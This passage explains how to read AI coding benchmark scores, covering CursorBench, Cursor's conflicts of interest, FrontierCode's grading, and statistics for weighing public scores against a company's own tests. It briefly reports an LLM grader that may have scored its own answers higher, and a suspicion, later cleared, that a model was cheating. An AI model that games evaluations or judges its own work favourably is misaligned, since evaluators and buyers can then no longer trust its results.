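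The largest gain came on Cursor's own test, CursorBench, though points on different benchmarks aren't strictly comparable. The training could have taught the model what Cursor's users need, or just how to do well on CursorBench. Because the test is modeled on how those users work, it is hard to tell which happened from the scores alone.

### Composer 2.5's rankings

Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, seemed to lead on CursorBench, though whether it did depends on the rivals' effort settings. It came third on an independent test, Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index. The CursorBench figures below come from Cursor's *Composer* page, and the index figures come from *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

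| Test and settings | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1, default effort | 63.2% | 61.6% | 59.2% |
| CursorBench 3.1, rivals at highest effort | 63.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| Coding Agent Index, rivals at highest effort | 63 | 67 | 65 |

Composer 2.5 led on CursorBench only when its rivals ran at their default settings. With the rivals at their highest settings, the three models finished in the same order on both tests, so the independent result doesn't contradict Cursor's. Comparing defaults is reasonable for a product that most people use without changing the settings, and Cursor published both sets of figures. It also quoted a statement in which Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third and praised its low cost.

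Composer 2.5 may even have fared better in the independent test. On the Coding Agent Index, it beat both rivals when those models ran in Cursor's harness instead of their makers' own. But one of the index's three parts, on which Composer 2.5 came first, used the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Artificial Analysis later dropped.

In November 2026, Composer 2.5's position looked much worse. It scored 27.7% on CursorBench 4.0, which put it 73rd of 81 entries on Cursor's leaderboard. Most models appear several times, at different effort settings. If each model counts once, at its best setting, Composer 2.5 was last of 19.

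This doesn't show that the launch figures were wrong. Version 4.0 introduced longer tasks, and scores generally fell. The best model on it reached 57.8%, whereas Claude Fable 5 had earlier scored 72.9%. The list also consisted largely of newer models and left out Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the two models Composer 2.5 nearly matched at launch, so it doesn't show whether Composer 2.5 had fallen behind them.

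Composer 2.5's low score is evidence against the suspicion that Cursor designs the test to flatter its own models. Cognition's SWE-2 also dropped to last place when Cognition made FrontierCode harder. If Cognition had wanted only an advertisement, it would have kept the old version. But Cursor lost little by publishing a poor score for Composer 2.5, because it had newer models to sell.

### Whether Cursor is neutral

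Anthropic used the 72.9% in *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about how Cursor tested Claude Fable 5. Anthropic calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because Cursor supports every major frontier model alongside its own.

Anthropic's description of Cursor as a neutral tester has some merit. Cursor sells access to models from many companies, so it has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate the quality of one of them, and its customers would notice if it recommended a bad model. Fable 5 did so well on the vaguest tasks that Nate Schmidt, the engineer who maintains Cursor's scores, suspected it might be cheating. His team read its reasoning on the hardest ones and found that it had solved problems no earlier model had. But Anthropic was promoting its own product, which gave it a strong incentive to describe the tester as neutral.

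But Cursor also sold a model that competed with Fable 5, and it depended on Anthropic for models that its customers wanted. These opposing interests don't necessarily cancel out.

The conflict is larger now that SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, owns Cursor. SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor in April 2026, and Verdict reports that the $60 billion purchase took effect on 14 August. Cursor describes Grok 4.7 as "our most capable model" in *Introducing Grok 4.7*. SpaceX also supplies computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*. Cursor's owner therefore competes with two of the labs on the leaderboard and earns money from them. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product became Grok Build at the end of November.

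The purchase also affected which models Cursor could test. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and give it no future ones. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) notes that the existing models remain available for now. CursorBench 4.1, the next version, lists none of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so its top-ranked model was not compared with some of the strongest competitors.

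Despite this, Grok does not rank highly on Cursor's leaderboard. In version 4.1, the best Grok entry is 22nd of 53, at 48.6%, and Grok 4.7 is eighth of the 12 models when each model is counted once. Cursor is not neutral, but the published results give little sign that it has used its position to favour its own models.

### The Grok 4.5 leak

CursorBench's hidden tasks are supposed to prevent contamination because they come from private code that other companies can't easily train on, but Cursor can train on that code. In July 2026 SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with Cursor on trillions of tokens of data from developers' sessions. In a footnote to the launch post, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, and Cursor left the score out.

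Cursor said that "the exact impact is unclear" and that it had removed the data for future models. Handy AI's *Model Drop* credits Cursor for the disclosure but objects that the affected test was the one written by the people who knew the data best. Both points are fair. Keeping a test private protects its owner from suspicion much less than it protects the owner's rivals. Only Cursor and SpaceX could have discovered this leak, and only they can confirm that later Grok models don't have the same advantage.

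### What publication changes

When CursorBench was internal, a lab that did well on it could hope for little more than Cursor's recommendation. A lab can use a public score in its own advertising, so labs now have a reason to train towards the test. They can't see the tasks, but they know that these are generally short, vague requests that call for large changes across several files. Training for that kind of work should help programmers who use agents as Cursor's engineers do, but it may help less at a bank whose programmers write long specifications and make small changes to old software. Readers could easily take the leaderboard's description, "real Cursor sessions", to mean a broader sample of users than the company's own staff.

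Cursor has a reason to choose tasks that suit its products. Version 3.1 added planning and code review, version 3.2 added instruction following, and version 4.0 added tasks such as managing long-running jobs. These additions make sense for a company whose users are giving agents more of this work. But each could also move a favoured model up or down, and Cursor would see the effect before publishing the new version.

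Even a small revision to a benchmark can change how models compare. For version 4.1, Cursor modified the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time. Eight models appear on both the 4.0 and 4.1 lists at matching effort settings. Averaged over those settings, Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon gained between 0.9 and 1.6 points, while the other five lost between 0.8 and 3.4. Grok 4.6's score rose five points relative to Claude Sonnet 5.5's.

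If the three models that gained had been picked at random from the eight, both Groks would have been among them about one time in nine, so their gains are very weak evidence of favouritism. The longer time limit may just suit slower models. A team inside Cursor can check this by looking at the individual tasks, but a customer comparing the two lists can't.

### FrontierCode as a comparison

Cognition's FrontierCode raises the same worry, since Cognition also sells a coding agent. But FrontierCode's 150 tasks come from open-source maintainers, who spent more than 40 hours on each, while CursorBench's tasks come from Cursor's own engineers.

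Lu and colleagues describe several kinds of grader. Ordinary tests check that the patch works and breaks nothing else. A scope check fails patches that touch files they should have left alone. The agent must also write its own tests, which the grader runs on the original, broken code. They must fail there, because a test that passes hasn't detected the problem. A language model judges style and readability. Another model adapts the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, so that a correct patch shouldn't fail just because it uses an unexpected function name, as happened on SWE-bench Verified.

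Before Cognition accepted a task for its FrontierCode benchmark, the task's author had to try to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, then try to write a good solution that the graders would wrongly reject. Cognition says FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than rival benchmarks, but it measured this itself, on tasks that outsiders can't see.

Cognition's rule for reporting scores leaves less room to choose convenient settings. Cognition runs each model five times at every effort level and reports the average at the best level. If Cursor had used this rule, Composer 2.5 would have ranked third. But the rule ignores what the extra effort costs, and picking the best of several noisy averages makes each score slightly too high.

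Outsiders can read FrontierCode's grading method and a worked example, but Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Cognition has opened the evaluation to all model makers, and Artificial Analysis includes it in its coding index. FrontierCode therefore has some outside use, which CursorBench lacks, but this is not equivalent to the audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

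### Hidden questions, public design

Both companies do part of what *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) recommends, which is to keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answers and the scoring rules. The design is an account of what the benchmark is meant to measure, together with evidence that its scores measure it.

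Their model is the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The College Board keeps its live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. Stanford publishes both the content and the design of its AI benchmark HELM, which leaves it open to contamination. Scale AI keeps the datasets for its SEAL leaderboards secret and reveals little about their design, so users have to trust the company.

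The argument for secrecy draws on economic models of how people respond to incentives. In one, an employer announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting an employee's tasks, so the employee spreads their effort across the tasks instead of concentrating on one. A lab that doesn't know whether the next CursorBench will emphasize refactoring or code review has a similar reason to improve at both. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that openness works better in some models, particularly if people respond to a known test by improving instead of gaming it.

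It is also harder to keep a test secret when testing AI models than when testing students, because testing a model through an API means sending every question to the company that runs it, and that company may keep a copy. This applies to CursorBench too, which is a good reason to replace its tasks regularly.

Cursor has published a fair amount about the benchmark's design, including the source of the tasks, their typical size and a few examples, but the leaderboard doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error for each score. The closest equivalent to the College Board's studies would be the data behind Cursor's March chart, updated for each new version. Without that data, customers can't check whether the harder tasks in version 4 still predict which models developers prefer.

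### A simulation of hidden benchmarks

Three of the same researchers worked on *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, which examines the effects of secrecy. The paper simulates a market over 40 monthly rounds, with six AI companies, one benchmark publisher and 51 groups of customers, along with funders, a regulator and the media. Each company has a level of ability in each of six areas, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge, and decides how to invest in improving them. Either a language model or a set of fixed rules makes those decisions, depending on the run.

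A benchmark score is a weighted sum of a company's abilities, plus noise. Customer satisfaction is also a weighted sum of those abilities, but the weights come from what customers need. The researchers measured the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark matched best. They then compared a market where all 13 benchmarks were public with one where all were private.

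In the runs with language models, keeping the questions private shrank the gap on ten benchmarks but widened it on the three for instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The reason is the assumption that hidden questions test a somewhat different mix of abilities from the one the benchmark is advertised as testing.

Suppose a medical benchmark is meant to be 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, and a model scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning:

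advertised mix: 0.65 × 50 + 0.35 × 70 = 57

hidden mix: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60

The score rises by three points, but the model is no better for doctors, who still need the knowledge. If the benchmark already overstated doctors' satisfaction with the model, it now overstates that satisfaction more. If the model had different abilities, the same change could lower the score and bring it closer to doctors' actual satisfaction.

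When the researchers gave the hidden questions the same weights as the public ones, this pattern disappeared. In the rule-based runs, at least 93% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, and hardly any from companies investing differently. The simulation therefore provides little evidence for or against the main argument for secrecy, that labs will stop training towards questions they can't see. It is more useful as a warning to owners of private tests that their hidden tasks may not reward the abilities described publicly.

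The researchers chose the benchmark weights and customers' needs partly by judgement, and they present the results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards. They left out companies' internal evaluations and the trials that business customers run before buying. They examined evaluators' conflicts of interest only in a small comparison about charging for submissions, which doesn't cover a company like Cursor that ranks its own model alongside its suppliers' models.

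## How to weigh a headline score against a product test

Unlike the customers in that simulation, real buyers can try a model before paying for it. Those who do can compare a public score from hundreds of tasks that aren't theirs with a private score from a smaller set of their own tasks. The highest-scoring model may differ between the two.

### Six questions to ask about a score

The launch post and its footnotes often answer the early questions, and a bad enough answer makes the later ones unnecessary.

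1. What did the test contain? A benchmark's name isn't enough. Claude Opus 5 at its "max" setting scored 70.0% on Cursor's CursorBench 3.2 and 46.6% on version 4.0. Epoch AI notes that when OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with its infrastructure. The kind of quality matters too. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, advises engineers to check an answer's facts separately from whether it sounds helpful, since training can raise one without the other.

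2. Under which settings did the model run? Besides effort, harness and number of attempts, these include the hardware. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only the computing resources. The score rose by 6 points between the tightest limits and none at all, partly because the model could then install large software packages without running out of memory. Anthropic suggests scepticism about any lead under 3 points until readers know that the setups matched.

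3. Who ran it? Epoch AI's check of GPQA scores gives no reason to assume that a developer's own figure is false. An independent figure can also be wrong, particularly in the first days after a launch. When Epoch AI tested open-weight models through different hosting companies, some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and they served a newer model noticeably worse than an established one. Agreement between two outside testers is better evidence than either result alone.

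4. What is missing? The easiest check is to compare the list of benchmarks with the one in the company's previous launch. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a way to predict a model's missing scores from a few known ones, using two underlying factors. Such a prediction shows what a typical model with the same published scores would get. It can't rule out that the company withheld a result because its model did unusually badly.

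5. How large is the error? Dividing a lead by its standard error gives a z-score. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), chance alone produces a z-score beyond 1 in either direction 32% of the time, and one beyond 1.96 only 5% of the time. Published standard errors may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines understate them by 40 to 60%. Comparing many models also produces more false leads, because six models make 15 pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows how to correct for that.

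6. How close are the tasks to the reader's own? Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 models on four commonsense benchmarks and on eight practical tasks that require common sense. The benchmarks consistently predicted results on only a few of the eight. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compared teams' rankings on public and hidden tests of AI agents. The rank correlation was 0.69 for planning, but for execution it was −0.13, which with only 13 teams is indistinguishable from zero.

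### Two models and 200 tickets

A software company is choosing between two models to answer its customers' support tickets. On a public benchmark of 500 tasks, model A scores 82% and model B scores 78%. The company then runs both on 200 of its own tickets. A passes 150 and B passes 162.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 134 | 16 |
| A fails | 28 | 22 |

The models had the same result on 156 tickets, so those don't help to separate them. B's lead comes from the other 44, of which it won 28 and A won 16. The difference is 12 tickets, or 6 percentage points. Miller's method for two models that answered the same questions gives the standard error of that lead:

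√((16 + 28)/200 − 0.06²) / √200 ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points

The company would have to use a standard error of 4.1 points if it had only the two totals and no record of which tickets each model passed.

The z-score is 6/3.3, or about 1.8. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to +12.5 points, so the result favours B but is not conclusive.

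More tickets would help. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports a gap of almost the same size, 6.2 points, between Claude Opus 4.7 at high and low effort. That comparison used 551 tasks, and its interval, 2.2 to 10.2, was entirely above zero. If B's true lead is 6 points and the models disagree as often as they did here, the company would need about 470 tickets for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

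### Combining the public and private results

A scores 4 points higher on the public benchmark, and the company shouldn't ignore that. But a lead on someone else's tasks doesn't guarantee the same lead on support tickets, so the company first has to use the result to predict how the two would compare on its own work.

Suppose the company estimates from the public lead that A is ahead by 2 points on these tickets, with a standard error of 6. Both numbers are judgements. The estimate is half the public lead because of evidence that rankings carry over only partly from one test to another. The standard error mostly reflects doubt about how well the benchmark represents support work. Sampling error on 500 tasks is about 1.25 points for the halved lead (2.5 for the full lead), so a benchmark with ten times as many tasks would hardly reduce the 6. A company with both public scores and its own test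 results for earlier models can improve on these guesses by checking how much of each public lead showed up in its own results.

The usual way to combine two estimates is to weight each by one divided by its standard error squared, so that the more precise one counts for more:

tickets: 1/3.3² ≈ 0.092

public benchmark: 1/6² ≈ 0.028

The tickets get 0.092/(0.092 + 0.028), or about 77% of the weight, and the benchmark gets 23%. A's predicted lead counts as negative, because it goes against B:

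B's combined lead = 0.77 × 6 + 0.23 × (−2) ≈ 4.2 points

standard error = 1/√(0.092 + 0.028) ≈ 2.9 points

The combined lead is about 1.4 standard errors above zero. On a normal curve, that corresponds to a 92% chance that B is the better model for these tickets.

The answer depends on what the company assumed about the benchmark and on how many tickets it ran. In the smaller tests below, B still leads by 6 points and the models disagree just as often.

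| Evidence | B's lead | Standard error | Chance that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tickets, no public score | 6.0 | 3.3 | 97% |
| 200 tickets; benchmark implies A ahead by 2, give or take 6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 92% |
| 200 tickets; A ahead by 2, give or take 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 77% |
| 200 tickets; A ahead by 4, give or take 3 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 60% |
| 100 tickets; A ahead by 2, give or take 6 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 79% |
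| 50 tickets; A ahead by 2, give or take 6 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 64% |

B stays ahead in every row, but a company that trusts the benchmark a lot, or that ran only 50 tickets, has learned much less. Choosing the weights after seeing which model they favour would be a mistake. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) found a related danger in using an older model's results as a starting estimate for a newer one. This improved rankings when the new model had few trials, but weighting the old results too heavily made the rankings worse once more trials had come in.

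The company can act on less than 95% confidence. If it has to pick one of the two, and they cost the same and fail in equally harmful ways, it should pick B even if it is only 60% confident that B is better. If it already uses A and switching would take a month of engineering, it might reasonably want more evidence or a bigger lead.

### How a company's own test can mislead it

The 3.3 points account for chance variation in which tickets came up and how each model answered them, but not for faults in the test.

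The tickets may not be fully independent. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if every question were independent. Fifty tickets about the same outage are related in the same way as fifty questions about one passage. If the company's 200 tickets were 100 pairs of near-duplicates, the 100-ticket row in the table would be more accurate.

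How the company collected the tickets can also decide the winner. Anthropic's guide recommends building tests from real failures, which is a good way to improve one product. But if the company already uses A, a set made from A's failures will be unusually hard for A, and B could win without being better. A random sample of recent tickets is fairer for choosing between models. The sample needs to be recent because products and customers change, and because stronger models may be better at work that nobody thought to test, as the code-review company Qodo discovered with Opus 4.5.

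Bad grading can do as much damage. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) had both people and the model GPT-5.6 Sol grade answers to questions about literature and language. Human graders gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 64.4% and Sol 59.9%, while Sol gave Gemini 52.9% and itself 56.0%, reversing their order. Sol may have favoured its own answers, though differences between the answers could also explain the reversal.

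A few such errors could change the result on the tickets. If A had passed six of the 28 tickets that only B seemed to pass, B's lead would fall from 6 points to 3, which is about one standard error. People should therefore regrade at least the 44 tickets on which the models differed, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They will also learn what kinds of mistakes each model makes, which can matter more than the number of mistakes. For example, if B gave customers a wrong refund on the 16 tickets that only B failed, those failures might outweigh the 28 on which A was merely unhelpful.

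### Cost per solved task

So far the two models have cost the same. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and accuracy in one number, the expected cost of getting a correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that it succeeds

In November 2026, Cursor's leaderboard listed these scores and costs for CursorBench 4.0, the coding test built from Cursor engineers' sessions. The last column is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved.

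| Model and effort | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 57.8% | $13.43 | about $23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 56.0% | $3.97 | about $7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 47.8% | $1.20 | about $2.50 |

A chart of scores alone would rank Opus at max first. But Opus at max costs more than three times as much per solved task as Opus at high, for a lead of 1.8 points. Cursor's warning about small differences may well apply to that lead.

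Sonnet is the cheapest per solved task, but that doesn't make it the best buy, because a failed task costs something too. Suppose a programmer who charges $60 an hour takes 40 minutes to finish whatever the model couldn't. Each failure then adds $40, and the average bill per task, including the model, is:

Sonnet, high: $1.20 + 0.522 × $40 ≈ $22.10

Opus, high: $3.97 + 0.440 × $40 ≈ $21.60

Opus, max: $13.43 + 0.422 × $40 ≈ $30.30

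Opus at high comes out slightly ahead. It costs $2.77 more per task than Sonnet, but its failure rate is 8.2 percentage points lower, so it is the better choice once a failure costs more than about $34. Moving up to max is worthwhile only if a failure costs more than about $530.

That last figure is unstable because, when two scores are close, a small change in either can double or halve the price of the extra success. On Cursor's version 4.1, Opus at max solved 58.1% at $11.88 a task and Opus at high solved 54.5% at $3.87, so the break-even cost of a failure drops to about $220. On both versions, Opus cost about $7 per solved task at high and more than $20 at max.

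These calculations assume that somebody notices every failure. If one failure in ten goes unnoticed and later costs $1,000, the average failure costs $136 instead of $40, and Opus at high beats Sonnet by about $8 a task. These figures may still understate the cost of using the models, because they leave out the time reviewers spend catching failures, and a stronger model's mistakes might be harder to spot.

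A customer also can't always get a correct answer by paying for more attempts. Erol and colleagues assume that attempts are independent, and their formula gives an infinite cost if a model has no chance of solving a task. This matters a great deal for hard tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) found that between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest pass rate, cost an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each one it didn't. Its total cost was $838 per solved task, compared with $19 for the cheapest model, Hunyuan hy4. A spending limit on each task could be worth more to a buyer than a slightly better model.

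For work that has to succeed every time, *Claw-Eval* (2026) divides the cost of three trials by the share of tasks a model solved in all three. GPT-5.4 cost $2.69 per task on that measure, and GLM-5 Turbo, which was almost as reliable, cost $0.58. Erol and colleagues also include a human expert as an option, which is sensible because the cheapest model can still cost more than a person.

### How people use leaderboards they distrust

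Few people do calculations like these before they choose a model. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, six of them students, about how they choose one. The paper reports that all eight doubted leaderboards but still used them as "weak priors", rough starting guesses that narrow the search.

Its detailed counts are more mixed. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and only three said they used one as a filter. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and one estimated that 90% of choices were made that way. They trusted peers most, independent testers next and the companies selling the models least. Seven wanted leaderboards to show costs. All eight liked sites where people vote on answers better than fixed benchmarks, though five said someone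 might manipulate the votes.

Eight people recruited through one university and its contacts can't show how common any of this is, and what people say about their habits may differ from what they do. But it can still be reasonable to use a leaderboard one distrusts. The company with the tickets did so when it took A to be ahead by 2 points, give or take 6. Colleagues' recommendations deserve similar caution, because five colleagues who read the same leaderboard are not five independent sources.

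The 19 practitioners interviewed for *More than Marketing?* used benchmark scores more often to reject models than to approve them. They could end a project over a bad score but rarely decided whether to launch based on a good one. One software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark. People working on speech recognition were happier with their benchmarks, which count the words a system gets wrong, because that is close to what users care about. In other fields, people in product and policy work often found even their own organizations' benchmarks inadequate for important decisions.

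### What different readers should ask

Buyers need to know which model does their own work at a price they can accept, and what happens when it fails. They need results at the effort setting they intend to pay for. On CursorBench 4.1, Claude Fable 5.2 at max solved 61.3% of tasks at $48.11 each, and Gemini 4 Neon at high solved 63.7% at $6.54. The scores are close, but Claude Fable 5.2 cost more than seven times as much.

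A journalist on launch day rarely has time to run a test, but can ask the company whether it ran the rival models itself, whether every model had the same settings, and how large the margin of error is. If the lead is 2 points and the company can't answer, "roughly level with its rivals" is a safer description than "the best". Checking again in a few weeks, when independent results are available, also helps.

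Investors need to know whether a high score will lead to lasting revenue. They can often ask for information the public can't see, such as how many customers renew, what it costs to serve them, and how the product's internal test results have changed over a year. If a company credits its score to a new technique, an investor should ask for a controlled comparison with and without it. *The novelty exposed* found one for only 19 of the 73 novelty claims in its sample of technical reports. The other claims may still be true, but a good score for the whole model doesn't show that the new technique produced it, or that rivals can't match it by other means.

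Policymakers usually need to know what a model can do, which a ranking doesn't show. A policy researcher in *More than Marketing?* said that a response to AI systems requires "understanding of the absolute capabilities, rather than the relative capabilities". Policymakers worried about danger should ask whether the testers tried hard enough to get a high score, with good tools, plenty of computation and several attempts, because a careless test will make a model look safer than it is.

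Governments have extra questions to ask when they buy AI. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) warns that an agent can do well on a simple benchmark and still struggle with ambiguous letters from citizens, or serve vulnerable groups worse than others. An average score can hide that difference between groups, so a public agency should ask for results by group.

### What a reader without a private test can conclude

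Public scores are still somewhat useful to someone who can't test anything. Epoch AI compared models' rankings across benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. These figures probably overstate how useful scores are for choosing among current models, because they include models released years apart, and nearly any test will rank a new model above a very old one.

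*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector work, comes closer to a buyer's situation because it combines public data with data from inside government. For question answering, a ranking from the public data alone had a correlation of 0.88 with the full ranking. The full ranking includes the public data, which guarantees some of that correlation. About 41% of the models still moved by five places or more between the two rankings, and the movement was greater among the higher-ranked models, the ones a buyer would consider.

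A reader can therefore use public scores to drop models that are far behind on several relevant tests and make a shortlist from the rest. The order within the shortlist is much weaker evidence. Without its 200-ticket test, the software company would have had only its estimate that A was ahead by 2 points, give or take 6, which gives A about a 63% chance of being the better model. A public lead of 20 points, halved in the same way and with the same uncertainty, would raise that chance to about 95%. At 63%, a lower price or a contract that is easy to leave is a better reason to choose a model than its benchmark lead.
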